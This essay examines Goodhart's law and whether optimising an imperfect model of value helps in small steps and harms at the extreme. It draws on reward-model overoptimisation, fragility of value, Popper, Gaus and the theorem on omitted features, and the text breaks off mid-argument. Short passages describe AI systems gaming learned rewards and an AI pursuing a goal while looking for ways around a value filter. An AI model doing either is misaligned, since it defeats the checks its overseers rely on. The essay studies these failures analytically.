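# Small-Scale and All-Out Optimisation of an Imperfect Model of Value

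## What the claim says and how optimisation is measured

An explicit model of the good is a stated or learned function that scores outcomes by how good they are, which people or machines use to choose between them. Such models always leave something out or get something wrong. One common view is that these errors matter little when the model guides small decisions in familiar situations, but matter a great deal when someone maximises the score.

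Height in basketball is a simple example of the pattern. Taller players reach rebounds higher up and contest shots more easily, and *A Systematic Review on Fitness Testing in Adult Male Basketball Players* reports that professionals tend to be taller than amateurs. *Basketball talent identification*, a meta-analysis, also lists height among the traits that separate elite players from the rest. A coach who knew only the heights of two strangers would do well to pick the taller one. This rule fails at the extreme. A coach who chose the tallest man on record would get Robert Wadlow, who stood 2.72 metres in June 1940. His overgrown pituitary gland produced too much growth hormone, and according to Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow*, he had difficulty getting around, wore leg braces and used a walking stick. He died at 22 from a septic blister caused by a badly fitted brace.

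### The two-part claim

Height in this case is a proxy, a score that someone optimises in place of what they want. When they want good outcomes overall, the proxy stands in for true value, meaning what the people concerned care about. For example, a statistician might build a welfare index from income, life expectancy and schooling, which ministers then use to compare policies. A charity evaluator estimates how many years of healthy life each charity adds per thousand dollars, and donors give to the charities at the top of the list. AI companies train reward models, which are networks that learn from people's preference judgements to score a system's outputs, and then tune the system to score well. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, they use reward models because judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human checking, and a network can predict that judgement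 with much less effort.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can go wrong. It may count only some of the things that matter, as a step count captures only part of health. The things that matter but are missing from the proxy are called omitted value. A proxy may also count the right things but weight them wrongly. Or it may track something that people don't value for its own sake but that correlates with what they do value, as height correlates with skill at basketball.

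The claim itself has two parts:

- When people use the proxy to pick modest improvements close to the present state or to usual behaviour, true value tends to rise. This is marginal optimisation.
- When they use it to find the highest-scoring outcome they can reach, however unfamiliar, true value tends to fall. This is wholesale optimisation.

Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. At first the count encourages research. Later the department's members publish many variations of one paper, and the count rises while the research gets worse. In the early phase the count is a "locally valid" proxy, meaning that raising it also raises true value within some neighbourhood of the starting point.

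Either part can fail. Neth points out that nothing guarantees local validity, and that optimising a bad enough proxy does damage from the first step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against reading too much into the second part. A positive correlation between proxy and target across ordinary cases does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, but it doesn't follow that every proxy turns harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse. Whether optimisation does harm depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

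*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises both parts of the claim. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about true value. The companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that however little information people can convey, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent do better than the present level. The theorem does not guarantee that the proxy people have written down will do this.

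"Harm" also needs a baseline. Neth compares the outcome of maximising the proxy with the best outcome anyone could have reached and with the outcome of leaving things alone. Maximising an imperfect score will almost inevitably fall short of the best outcome, which would trouble few people. The claim is troubling because maximising the proxy could also leave people worse off than when they started.

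### Three things "marginal" can mean

People who say that a model of value is safe "on the margin" may have any of three things in mind.

Optimisation can be small-scale in the sense that it stays close to the present state. For example, if a minister uses a welfare index to choose between a slightly higher and a slightly lower fuel tax, the world stays familiar whichever tax scores higher.

Small-scale optimisation can also mean weak selection among options. Taking the better-scoring of two draft letters applies very little pressure compared with generating ten thousand drafts and keeping the top scorer. Selection can also be softened by choosing through a lottery that favours high scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring option. *Don't over-optimize things*, a post about everyday decisions, credits Jan Kulveit with the slogan "argmax -> softmax" for this approach.

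In the remaining sense, optimisation is small-scale when it guides only a small share of all decisions. For example, a foundation may use a cost-effectiveness score to allocate one per cent of its budget and leave the rest to its staff's judgement.

These come apart easily. Choosing the best of ten thousand nearly identical drafts is strong selection over a tiny distance. Choosing between two constitutions by a welfare index is about the weakest selection there is, and one of the options may be a revolution. The foundation's one per cent may go to whichever of five thousand projects has the highest score, so that a small share of the money undergoes the full force of the maximisation. And a gentle nudge stops being small in the third sense when one system applies it to a billion conversations. Neth treats scale of deployment as a danger separate from the amount of optimisation pressure for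 much this reason, since a failure that would matter little in one person's decisions matters far more across a planet. (Whether many small decisions add up to a large one is a problem of its own, and comes later.)

Evidence about one sense of "small-scale" need not carry over to the others. OpenAI reports that people significantly preferred the answers from WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, when a reward model picked the best of just four. This is good evidence that weak selection by a reward model helps, but it has almost no bearing on whether a welfare index is a reliable guide to modest tax reforms, where the worry is distance, or on what happens when every office in a country adopts the same score.

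### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, and the name comes from monetary economics. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither version explains why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the causes into four types.

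Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall caused by noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the goal plus a random error. Selecting for a high proxy score then favours large positive errors as well as true value, so the selected option's true value will on average be lower than its score. For example, the tallest of a hundred ordinary men is probably better at basketball than most of the others, but probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

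Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. They describe two ways this can happen. The model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a stretch of curve too short to show the bend, or the world may work differently in that region. Wadlow is an example of the second. He grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disease, which has little in common with whatever makes one healthy man ten centimetres taller than another. Measuring healthy men, however carefully, would not have revealed what the disease does to the legs.

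In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the scores without improving anyone's learning. Marks really were correlated with learning, but this did not mean that changing the marks would change the learning.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In *Goodhart's Law*, Bloom and Nesov retell the story of a Soviet factory whose overseers graded it on the number of shoes it produced, so it made a larger number of tiny, useless shoes.

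The extremal variant bears most directly on the two-part claim, because it alone is defined by a relationship that holds nearby and fails far out. Regressional error is present at every scale. In its simplest form, it makes the chosen option worse than its score suggests, but not worse than a less heavily selected option. Exceptions depend on how often very large errors occur, which is covered in the analysis of noisy scores. The causal variant depends mostly on the kind of action taken. Altering one mark is as useless as altering a thousand, although Manheim and Garrabrant note cases where a moderate intervention works better than an extreme one. The adversarial variant depends on who else is present and what they stand to gain. It can also worsen as the stakes rise, but a small decision gives no protection if somebody has already rigged the score.

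Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide some experimental support for putting the extremal variant first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they optimised language models against a learned reward and found that a separate, trusted score rose and then fell. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the fall. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model learns that longer is better and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They set adversarial effects aside because they judged their models too weak to manipulate the reward on purpose, a judgement that does not extend to today's models.

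The variants often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say, and a real failure may not sort neatly into one of them.

### Measuring how hard someone has optimised

To test whether small amounts of optimisation help and large amounts harm, one needs a way to say how much optimisation has taken place. The usual measure in work on language models is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It starts from a reference distribution, the ordinary spread of outputs before anyone selects among them, and measures how far the optimised distribution has moved away. If p(y) is the probability of output y under the reference and q(y) its probability after optimisation, then

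KL = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of ln( q(y) / p(y) ).

The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with logarithms to base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Altering a fair coin to land heads every time gives ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is exactly one bit. More generally, restricting a system to a subset of its usual outputs, without changing their relative odds, gives the negative logarithm of that subset's original probability. Restricting it to the top thousandth of its outputs gives about 6.9 nats.

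The simplest way to apply a known amount of pressure is best-of-n: draw n outputs from the reference distribution, score each with the proxy, and keep the one with the highest score. The usual formula for its KL divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference distribution, rank all possible outputs by proxy score and let u be the fraction of the reference distribution that scores below a given output. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a level u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winner's distribution gives ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is close to ln n because best-of-n resembles a draw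 from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would have a divergence of exactly ln n. The true figure is a little lower because the winner sometimes falls outside the top 1/n.

For n = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 8,192 it gives 9.01 − 1.00, or about 8.0 nats. Drawing 512 times as many samples therefore multiplies the measured pressure by a little over four. Because the pressure grows roughly with the logarithm of n, best-of-n works well for light optimisation but needs very many samples for anything heavier. Reaching 10 nats, as OpenAI typically has with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, would take about 60,000 samples per answer.

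Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the actual divergence, which can be far lower. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, selection can at most pick the good one every time. The divergence therefore never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8 at n = 16 and grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 16 that is 480δ, which is negligible for paragraphs of free text but not for yes-or-no answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the formula as an equality to convert a range of 0 to 5 nats into 1 to 405 samples,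 while *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats it as an upper bound and takes all reward models to be under the same pressure at a given n.

KL is less reliable for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, step by step, towards outputs that score well. Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in the proxy. Some of the change in the model is unrelated to the reward. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods, though it works well within one.

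They also noted that a very small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Suppose optimisation raises the rate of an action from once in a million times to once in a hundred, and leaves the relative frequencies of all other actions unchanged. The action is now ten thousand times as common, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the better of two samples. The divergence is the same whether the action is using a harmless turn of phrase or deleting a customer's records. KL measures selection, meaning how unusual the new behaviour would have been under the old distribution, and not how much the world changes or how many people are affected.

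## Philosophical arguments for and against staying close to the familiar

People argued for small steps on philosophical grounds long before anyone could test the idea on a language model. They gave different explanations of what goes wrong far from the familiar, so an objection that refutes one argument may not refute another.

### Moral theories that agree about ordinary cases

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, starts with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. We call all three "happiness" because they usually go together. Everyone can agree that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain without deciding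 which of the three the word refers to.

Alexander then imagines two people who learned the word from the same ordinary cases but formed slightly different concepts. One scores Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the other scores Finland at 4.5 and Costa Rica at 5. Both put Costa Rica above North Korea. They might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions and never find out that they mean different things by it.

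He thinks morality works the same way. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People learn what "good" means from ordinary cases: stealing from the poor is bad, giving to charity is good.
2. Many moral theories fit those cases about equally well.
3. Theories that fit the same ordinary cases can give opposite verdicts on extreme ones.
4. So a theory's success with ordinary cases is little reason to trust it with extreme ones.

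He illustrates this with the Bay Area transit map. From Balboa Park to West Oakland it makes no difference which train you take, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

The phrase "tails coming apart" suggests a milder divergence than the train map does. The person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip, but still has a very good one. If two bell-curve traits have a correlation of 0.8, someone four standard deviations above average on one will on average be 3.2 above on the other. If moral theories were related like that, maximising by the wrong theory would still produce something excellent by the standards of the right one. Alexander doubts that they are, because a religious believer would see a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from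 variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have a great deal in common, but given unlimited power, the former would aim for universal bliss and the latter for nothingness. These examples make it believable that some pairs of theories lead to opposite extremes, though they can't show how common such pairs are.

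People also agree less about familiar situations than the argument assumes. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists moral outlooks on which the present world is already a catastrophe. For opponents of abortion, the catastrophe is more than 70 million abortions a year. For cosmopolitans, it is closed borders and children dying of preventable diseases. For those who give weight to animals, it is the tens of billions living in misery on farms. People do agree, more narrowly, on how to make a given person's life somewhat better. Giving people money, education or health usually helps them, whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experience, satisfied preferences or a list of objective goods such as friendship and knowledge.

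MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a contingent fact about our world. They suggest it holds because theories of wellbeing become popular by matching intuitions about practical cases, and those intuitions are fairly uniform. If so, the agreement between theories is weak evidence that any of them is true, since philosophers would have dropped any that conflicted with those intuitions.

Alexander considers the divergence a deep problem only for subjectivists like himself, who think that morality is about our own conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts can answer that we should do what is actually right. That person doesn't have to worry that there may be no answer at the extremes, but still has to find the answer, and has the same ordinary cases to learn from.

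### Losing one component of value

Choosing the wrong theory is dangerous, but so is having one that is nearly right with a piece missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that human value has many components, and that more than one of them is so important that losing it alone would leave the future almost worthless. It adds that an optimiser has no reason to preserve what its goal omits, and concludes that a goal could include almost everything people care about and still lead to an almost worthless future.

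Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single human value could be disastrous, though he doesn't claim this of every value. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of helping a friend, but not whether any friend got help, would settle for the feeling. One that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't certain that such a mind is possible.

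The value lost by omitting one component depends on how the components combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a model in which they multiply. If six factors, each scored between 0 and 1, have the values 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because of the one low score. If the same factors were added instead, losing one entirely would reduce the total by at most about 21 per cent. Multiplication seems right for consciousness, since it's hard to see what the other goods would be worth if nobody experienced anything, but it seems less obviously right for music.

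The premise about optimisers also needs care. As a reply to *On the fragility of values* points out, the modern world doesn't try to maximise carbon dioxide and produces plenty of it anyway. Something missing from the goal can survive as a by-product or because it is useful. (Neth gives formal conditions under which it doesn't.)

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a model of value with one component missing is a poor example of a model that is slightly wrong. Grace compares removing boredom from human values to removing the nose from a face. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a person listing human values might forget boredom, but a network that learns from many examples makes a different sort of mistake, and the faces such networks generate nearly all have noses.

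A small calculation shows why the sort of mistake matters. Suppose value is freedom multiplied by comfort, and a planner has 100 units of effort to divide between them. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives 2,500. A planner with a slightly wrong idea of their importance, who chooses 45 and 55, gets 2,475 and loses one per cent. A planner who has never heard of freedom puts all 100 units into comfort and gets nothing. *On the fragility of values* reaches a similar view: values are fairly robust once someone has specified them completely, and the fragile part is specifying them. (Formal results on small errors come later.)

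Grace adds that "human values" covers a range of values, because people would probably still differ after long reflection. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other people. She concludes that the question is quantitative, and that nobody knows how close an AI's values need to be.

Her faces are weaker evidence than they appear, however, because they are typical faces. A network can produce typical faces well even if the face it would rate best is very odd. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on how human-like the motivations of a safe AI must be, contrasts sorting photographs of cats with producing the most cat-like image possible. He suspects that sorting tolerates a less accurate concept of a cat, because it puts no optimisation pressure on the concept. Yudkowsky's own position has moved in this direction. In a later comment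 that Carlsmith quotes, he no longer expects AI developers to get everything right except one component. He expects them to get some terms roughly right on the training examples, but expects the maximum outside those examples to be far from what they hoped for. This is the same worry about extrapolation that Alexander raises, and examples of typical faces don't settle it.

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of long-term goals that aren't exactly right would create a roughly valueless world, but he denies that a safe AI needs goals anyone would want to optimise that hard. It needs to reject dangerous options, and a value can do this by acting as a filter. An honest person, for example, rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Two people may have slightly different concepts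 of honesty and agree in nearly every real case, so if we trust one of them in an unusual situation, we needn't expect disaster from the other just because their concepts differ. On this account, an error that would be ruinous in a goal being optimised could be harmless in a value used as a filter.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a filter can fail if the AI is also pursuing some goal tenaciously. Such an AI has reason to look for ways around the filter, and if it must not lie, it may find an equally harmful way to pursue the goal without lying. The filter then has to be accurate in exactly the cases where breaking it would help the AI achieve its goal.

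He also notes that the argument for fragility would apply between humans, and even to one human at different ages. A believer in fragility can reply that AIs differ from us far more than we differ from each other. But if slight differences are enough to make the outcome bad, this reply doesn't help, and we should worry about any person with enough power to remake the world.

### Being unsure what to maximise

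Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Holden Karnofsky, who counts himself a member, came to doubt that this goal is as harmless as it sounds. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), he argues that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have the right thing. Since nobody can define or reliably measure the good, and effective altruists disagree about it, he argues that they shouldn't pursue it without limits.

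Some utilitarians think a future with more people is better, and others think nearly the opposite. If both groups maximised without restraint, they would be enemies. Utilitarians also disagree about whether their theory supports keeping promises and telling the truth when a lie would raise more money. Karnofsky thinks that if even 20 per cent of them decided against honesty, the whole community would become noticeably untrustworthy, and the other 80 per cent might then have less reason to stay honest.

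One objection is that all these results are bad, so anyone maximising correctly would avoid them. Karnofsky doubts that anybody can argue this convincingly enough to restrain a whole movement. He adds that spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve. Someone can consistently think that lies reduce the total good and that a campaign to maximise the total good would produce more liars.

A decision theorist might instead object that we should respond to uncertainty by averaging the theories, weighting each by its probability, and maximising the average, rather than by giving up on maximising. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much depends on the averaging with a case that gives equal weight to three versions of utilitarianism, which differ over whether there is a limit to how good or how bad things can get. "Common-sense utopia" is a happy, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people,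 confined to our solar system.

| Theory | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limit on good and bad | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limit on good only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

One policy is cautious, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Another is ambitious, with a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. Averaging the rows without adjusting them gives about 0.53 for the cautious policy and about −333 for the ambitious one.

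But the theories have no natural common scale, so setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on each of them was a choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the policies come out nearly level if one instead equalises how widely each theory's values vary. If one matches the theories pair by pair, on the comparisons where they seem to agree, the ambitious policy comes out well ahead. So the choice of policy isn't settled, even though all three theories rank the four outcomes in the same order.

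So the averaging strategy replaces one contestable model with another, and Karnofsky's warning applies to the new one too. But the decision theorist is right that being "really sure" can't be the standard, because nobody is sure that moderation is right either. Karnofsky gives no estimate of how often maximisers go wrong, and he thinks effective altruists mostly avoid these pitfalls because they are reasonable people with mixed values. A commenter on his essay argues that most of the social pressure on them already pushes towards moderation.

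### Reforming a society without a map

Karl Popper made the classic political case for small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed utopian social engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, and favoured piecemeal engineering, which tackles the most urgent evils one by one. He argued that every reform has unforeseen consequences, and that reformers can correct these only if they can tell which change caused which effect. A government that changes everything at once can't tell. He also argued that rebuilding a society takes concentrated power, and that those who hold it tend to suppress the complaints that would have alerted them to their mistakes. He concluded that reformers should work on one institution at a time, such as health insurance, so that a failure does limited damage and they can put it right.

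This argument would hold even if the blueprint described a perfect society, because it depends on whether people can notice errors and undo them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) Popper allowed that a piecemeal reform could be as large as a new constitution, and he thought it differed from utopian engineering mainly in the reformers' caution and readiness for surprises. On this view, size matters only because large changes are usually harder to monitor and reverse. Small changes can also be impossible to reverse, as the release of a few rabbits in Australia was.

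Gerald Gaus (2018), restating the case he made in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, argues that our judgement of an ideal society is unreliable, and so a poor reason to pass up improvements close to what we have now. In his view, how just a society is depends on how its institutions interact. We can predict those interactions only for societies much like our own, because that is where our social science gets its evidence, and an ideal society would usually be very different from ours.

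Gaus's worked example has four areas: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. A society can run each by market (M), bureaucracy (B) or democratic vote (D), which makes 81 possible societies. Ours is BMMM, with bureaucrats providing public goods and markets handling the rest, and it scores 50 for justice. A certain kind of socialist believes that DMDD would score 100. Putting public goods to a vote gives DMMM, which is closer to that ideal, but because incomes are still unequal the rich might control the vote, so justice falls to 40. Handing incomes to a bureaucracy instead gives BMBM, which scores 60 but, in this socialist's view, leads away from the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma between local improvement and pursuit of the ideal The Choice. The local gain need not be small. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes a passage from the book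 that describes such improvements as "relatively certain (perhaps large)".

If pursuing the ideal led either to 100 or to a permanent 40, it would beat a certain 60 in expected value whenever the chance of success exceeded one third. Gaus would answer that nobody can say whether the chance is above or below a third, because outside our neighbourhood we have what he calls "hunches, hopes and dreams" and no usable probabilities. He expects the socialists to change their minds about DMDD once they have lived in something closer to it.

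The dilemma is less forced than he suggests. The society in the example could take the 60 first and then vote on public goods, which would bring it to DMBM, the last stop before the ideal on the socialist's own map. The Choice arises only when taking the local gain blocks the path to the ideal.

Wiens (2017) objects more broadly that thinking of politics as mountain climbing may hide other parts of the problem. Gaus replies that the landscape is a formal model and that one could replace its peaks and slopes with notation without changing anything.

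### Minor peaks and bad starting points

A society that only ever makes small improvements can get stuck where no small change would help, even though a very different arrangement would be much better. *Political idealism leads us astray*, from the Niskanen Center, raises this objection to Gaus using the image of a climber: we may not need to know where Everest is to know which way is up, but why think that we are standing on a tall mountain?

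The model gives a rough idea of how serious this is. If the institutions don't interact at all, there is one peak and climbing always reaches it. At the other extreme, if they interact so strongly that changing any one of them gives the society a new random score, there are nine peaks on average, because each of the 81 societies has a one in nine chance of outscoring all eight neighbours that differ from it in a single area. The complexity theorist Scott Page, whose model Gaus borrows, uses ten areas. That makes 59,049 societies and, by the same reasoning, about 2,800 peaks, only one of which is the highest.

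Gaus accepts that climbers, who move only by small steps, get stuck. He compares them with Sony's engineers perfecting the Betamax video recorder, and suggests that a sensible manufacturer would have most teams working on small improvements and a few on radical ones. He also thinks people with different views of justice can point out better options nearby that others have overlooked.

These concessions don't remove a tension in the argument. On the most rugged landscape, knowing a society's score doesn't help predict its neighbours' scores, so a one-step reform is as much of a gamble as a revolution. Gaus needs institutions to interact enough to make the ideal hard to judge from here, but not so much that neighbouring societies are just as hard to judge. He cites field evidence from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that changing any one rule in an institution "may lead to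 very different outcomes". This is a reason to distrust small reforms as well as blueprints.

A more basic objection is that closeness to the status quo has no moral value in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that often even the victims couldn't see that these were wrong. A model of the good that fitted the familiar judgements of a slave-owning society would have been wrong even about that society's own practices.

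I think the best reply on behalf of Popper and Gaus is to give up any claim that the present is good. Their arguments concern knowledge, and support staying close to the evidence. That often means staying close to the present, but not always. A country with no public health insurance can study dozens that have it, so adopting it would change a lot in that country without going far beyond what has been tried elsewhere.

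### What caution forgoes

If the best futures are far better than merely good ones, people who choose caution may give up most of the value they could have had. The argument has three premises: that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, that a society is unlikely to end up in that range without aiming for it, and that people who pursue only modest improvements never aim for it.

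*No Easy Eutopia* gives reasons to think that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if it's exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction. They then model value as the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best in a thousand reaches 0.48. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

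*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than nothing. This is a serious gap in a comparison with caution, because cautious people are trying to avoid such futures. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* stresses that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one might still be wildly better than today's world.

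How much risk the argument justifies depends on which moral theory is right. In the table above, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 if value has no limits and 0.8 if it does. Someone who holds the unlimited theory and could have that utopia for certain should prefer a gamble between the best future and extinction if the chance of success exceeds one in 10,000. On either of the other theories, the chance would have to exceed four in five. The theories diverge about extreme cases in the way Alexander described, so the case for the gamble relies on moral judgement where it's least reliable.

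The narrowness of the target also counts against the conclusion. If most futures that look wonderful fall far short of the best, a maximiser with a slightly wrong model will probably fall short too, after giving up the safer future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) replies that narrow targets aren't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people designed them to fly. But engineers could build another prototype when one crashed. The example therefore supports pursuing ambitious goals by trial and error, which Popper could have accepted more easily than trying to reach them in one step.

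How much a society loses by being cautious therefore depends heavily on whether the opportunity will still be there later. If it will, the society can improve in small steps and aim higher once it has learned more about what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some opportunities may be lost. The first wave of settlement beyond the solar system could fix who controls nearly all the resources that will ever be available, and settlement could begin within years or decades if AI speeds up industry enough. In that case, waiting would also be a large and irreversible decision.

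### How far is too far

None of these arguments establishes how close to the familiar to stay, and distance itself is hard to define. In Gaus's example, the socialist regards BMBM as a step away from the ideal, but on another perspective Gaus describes, with the same ideal, BMBM is on the way to it. BMMM and BMBM each differ from DMDD in three areas, so by that count moving from one to the other leads neither closer nor further away. Technology also changes where moral theories disagree. Alexander remarks that utilitarianism works fine as long as it's hard to create and destroy people. If that became easy, moral theories could disagree about an everyday decision.

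A note in *No Easy Eutopia* compares moral theories to curves that pass through the same points but take wildly different values elsewhere. For example, y = x and y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) agree at 0, 1 and 2 whatever the value of c. If c is a thousandth, they differ by 0.006 at x = 3, 0.72 at x = 10 and about 970 at x = 100. If c is a millionth, they differ by less than 1 at x = 100. Someone who has seen only the three shared points knows that the curves may diverge, but can't tell whether they do so at 10 or at 10 million. To find out, they need evidence from larger values of x or a reason to think that c is small.

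## What happens to values the model leaves out

Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile relied on the premise that an optimiser has no reason to preserve what its goal omits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly worried that a system that optimises a few of many variables will often push the rest to extreme values, and that people may care about some of those variables. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised this worry as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Neth accepts the theorem but disputes their account of when such optimisation leaves people worse off.

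### A fixed budget and a partial score

In the model, a list of features describes the state of the world, and people want more of each.

- Every feature has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
- Every state has a cost, which must stay within a fixed budget. Raising any one feature while the others stay put always costs more.
- True value depends on all the features and rises with each of them.
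- The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.

An optimiser changes the world step by step, never exceeding the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model doesn't restrict the route in any other way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. Suppose one were above its minimum. The optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on that feature. Because every feature uses resources, this would free some to increase a feature that the proxy does count. The proxy would then rise, so the original state could not have been its maximum.

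One example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include only revenue and engagement in the score, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. To represent users' limited attention, the example requires that the squares of the four features add up to no more than 100. The platform starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being. As the optimiser raises the score, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two features the designers include in the score.

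If no feature can go below zero, fully optimising a score that counts all four features ends with 5 of each, for a total of 20. The total is 17.3 if the score counts three features, 14.1 if it counts two, and 10 if it counts one. The omitted features always end at zero, but leaving out one of the four lowers the total by only 13 per cent. The loss is that small because this example adds its features instead of multiplying them.

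The proof doesn't use any facts about true value, so, as Neth points out, it also applies to proxies that merely correlate with what people want. One example is the department that counts publications, if it cares only about the quality of its research. When quality and quantity both take time, maximising the number of publications reduces quality to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before. Neth offers this as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

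### What the proof takes for granted

The proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assumes that every cut to an omitted feature frees resources for something the proxy counts. In the paper's published reviews, a referee for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, complained that this kind of assumption was "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader might miss it. The assumption is often false. For example, a factory owner who cares only about output gains nothing by letting the workers fall ill, because ill workers produce less.

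A model that leaves out a value can still be a good guide to some actions and a bad guide to others. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on how to model Goodhart's law, describes a factory whose managers measure success by the number of nails it makes. Adding machines raises the number without affecting the size or strength of each nail, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. It's a bad guide to the choice of mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails by making each one smaller. Even a cautious change of mould can therefore do harm that a huge purchase of machines would not.

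Economists found the same trade-off in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* mainly uses a model in which a worker's costs depend only on the total effort devoted to all tasks. An employer who raises the pay for one task therefore draws some attention away from the others.

The optimiser must also be able to affect the omitted features. Another NeurIPS referee objected that the model assumes an agent with general abilities, whereas engineers build AI systems for specific, limited tasks and test them for acceptable performance. This objection is weaker now than in 2020 because companies deploy general-purpose agents, but it still holds for a system that can only rank search results.

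Finally, the proof needs a proxy that can always go higher if more resources become available. A proxy with a modest target seems safer. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that makes widgets. If its goal is to make as many as possible, taking over the world's widget industry helps. If its goal is to make 15, it could apparently just do its job. But suppose its score is minus the square of its distance from 15, and output varies by chance. The average score is then

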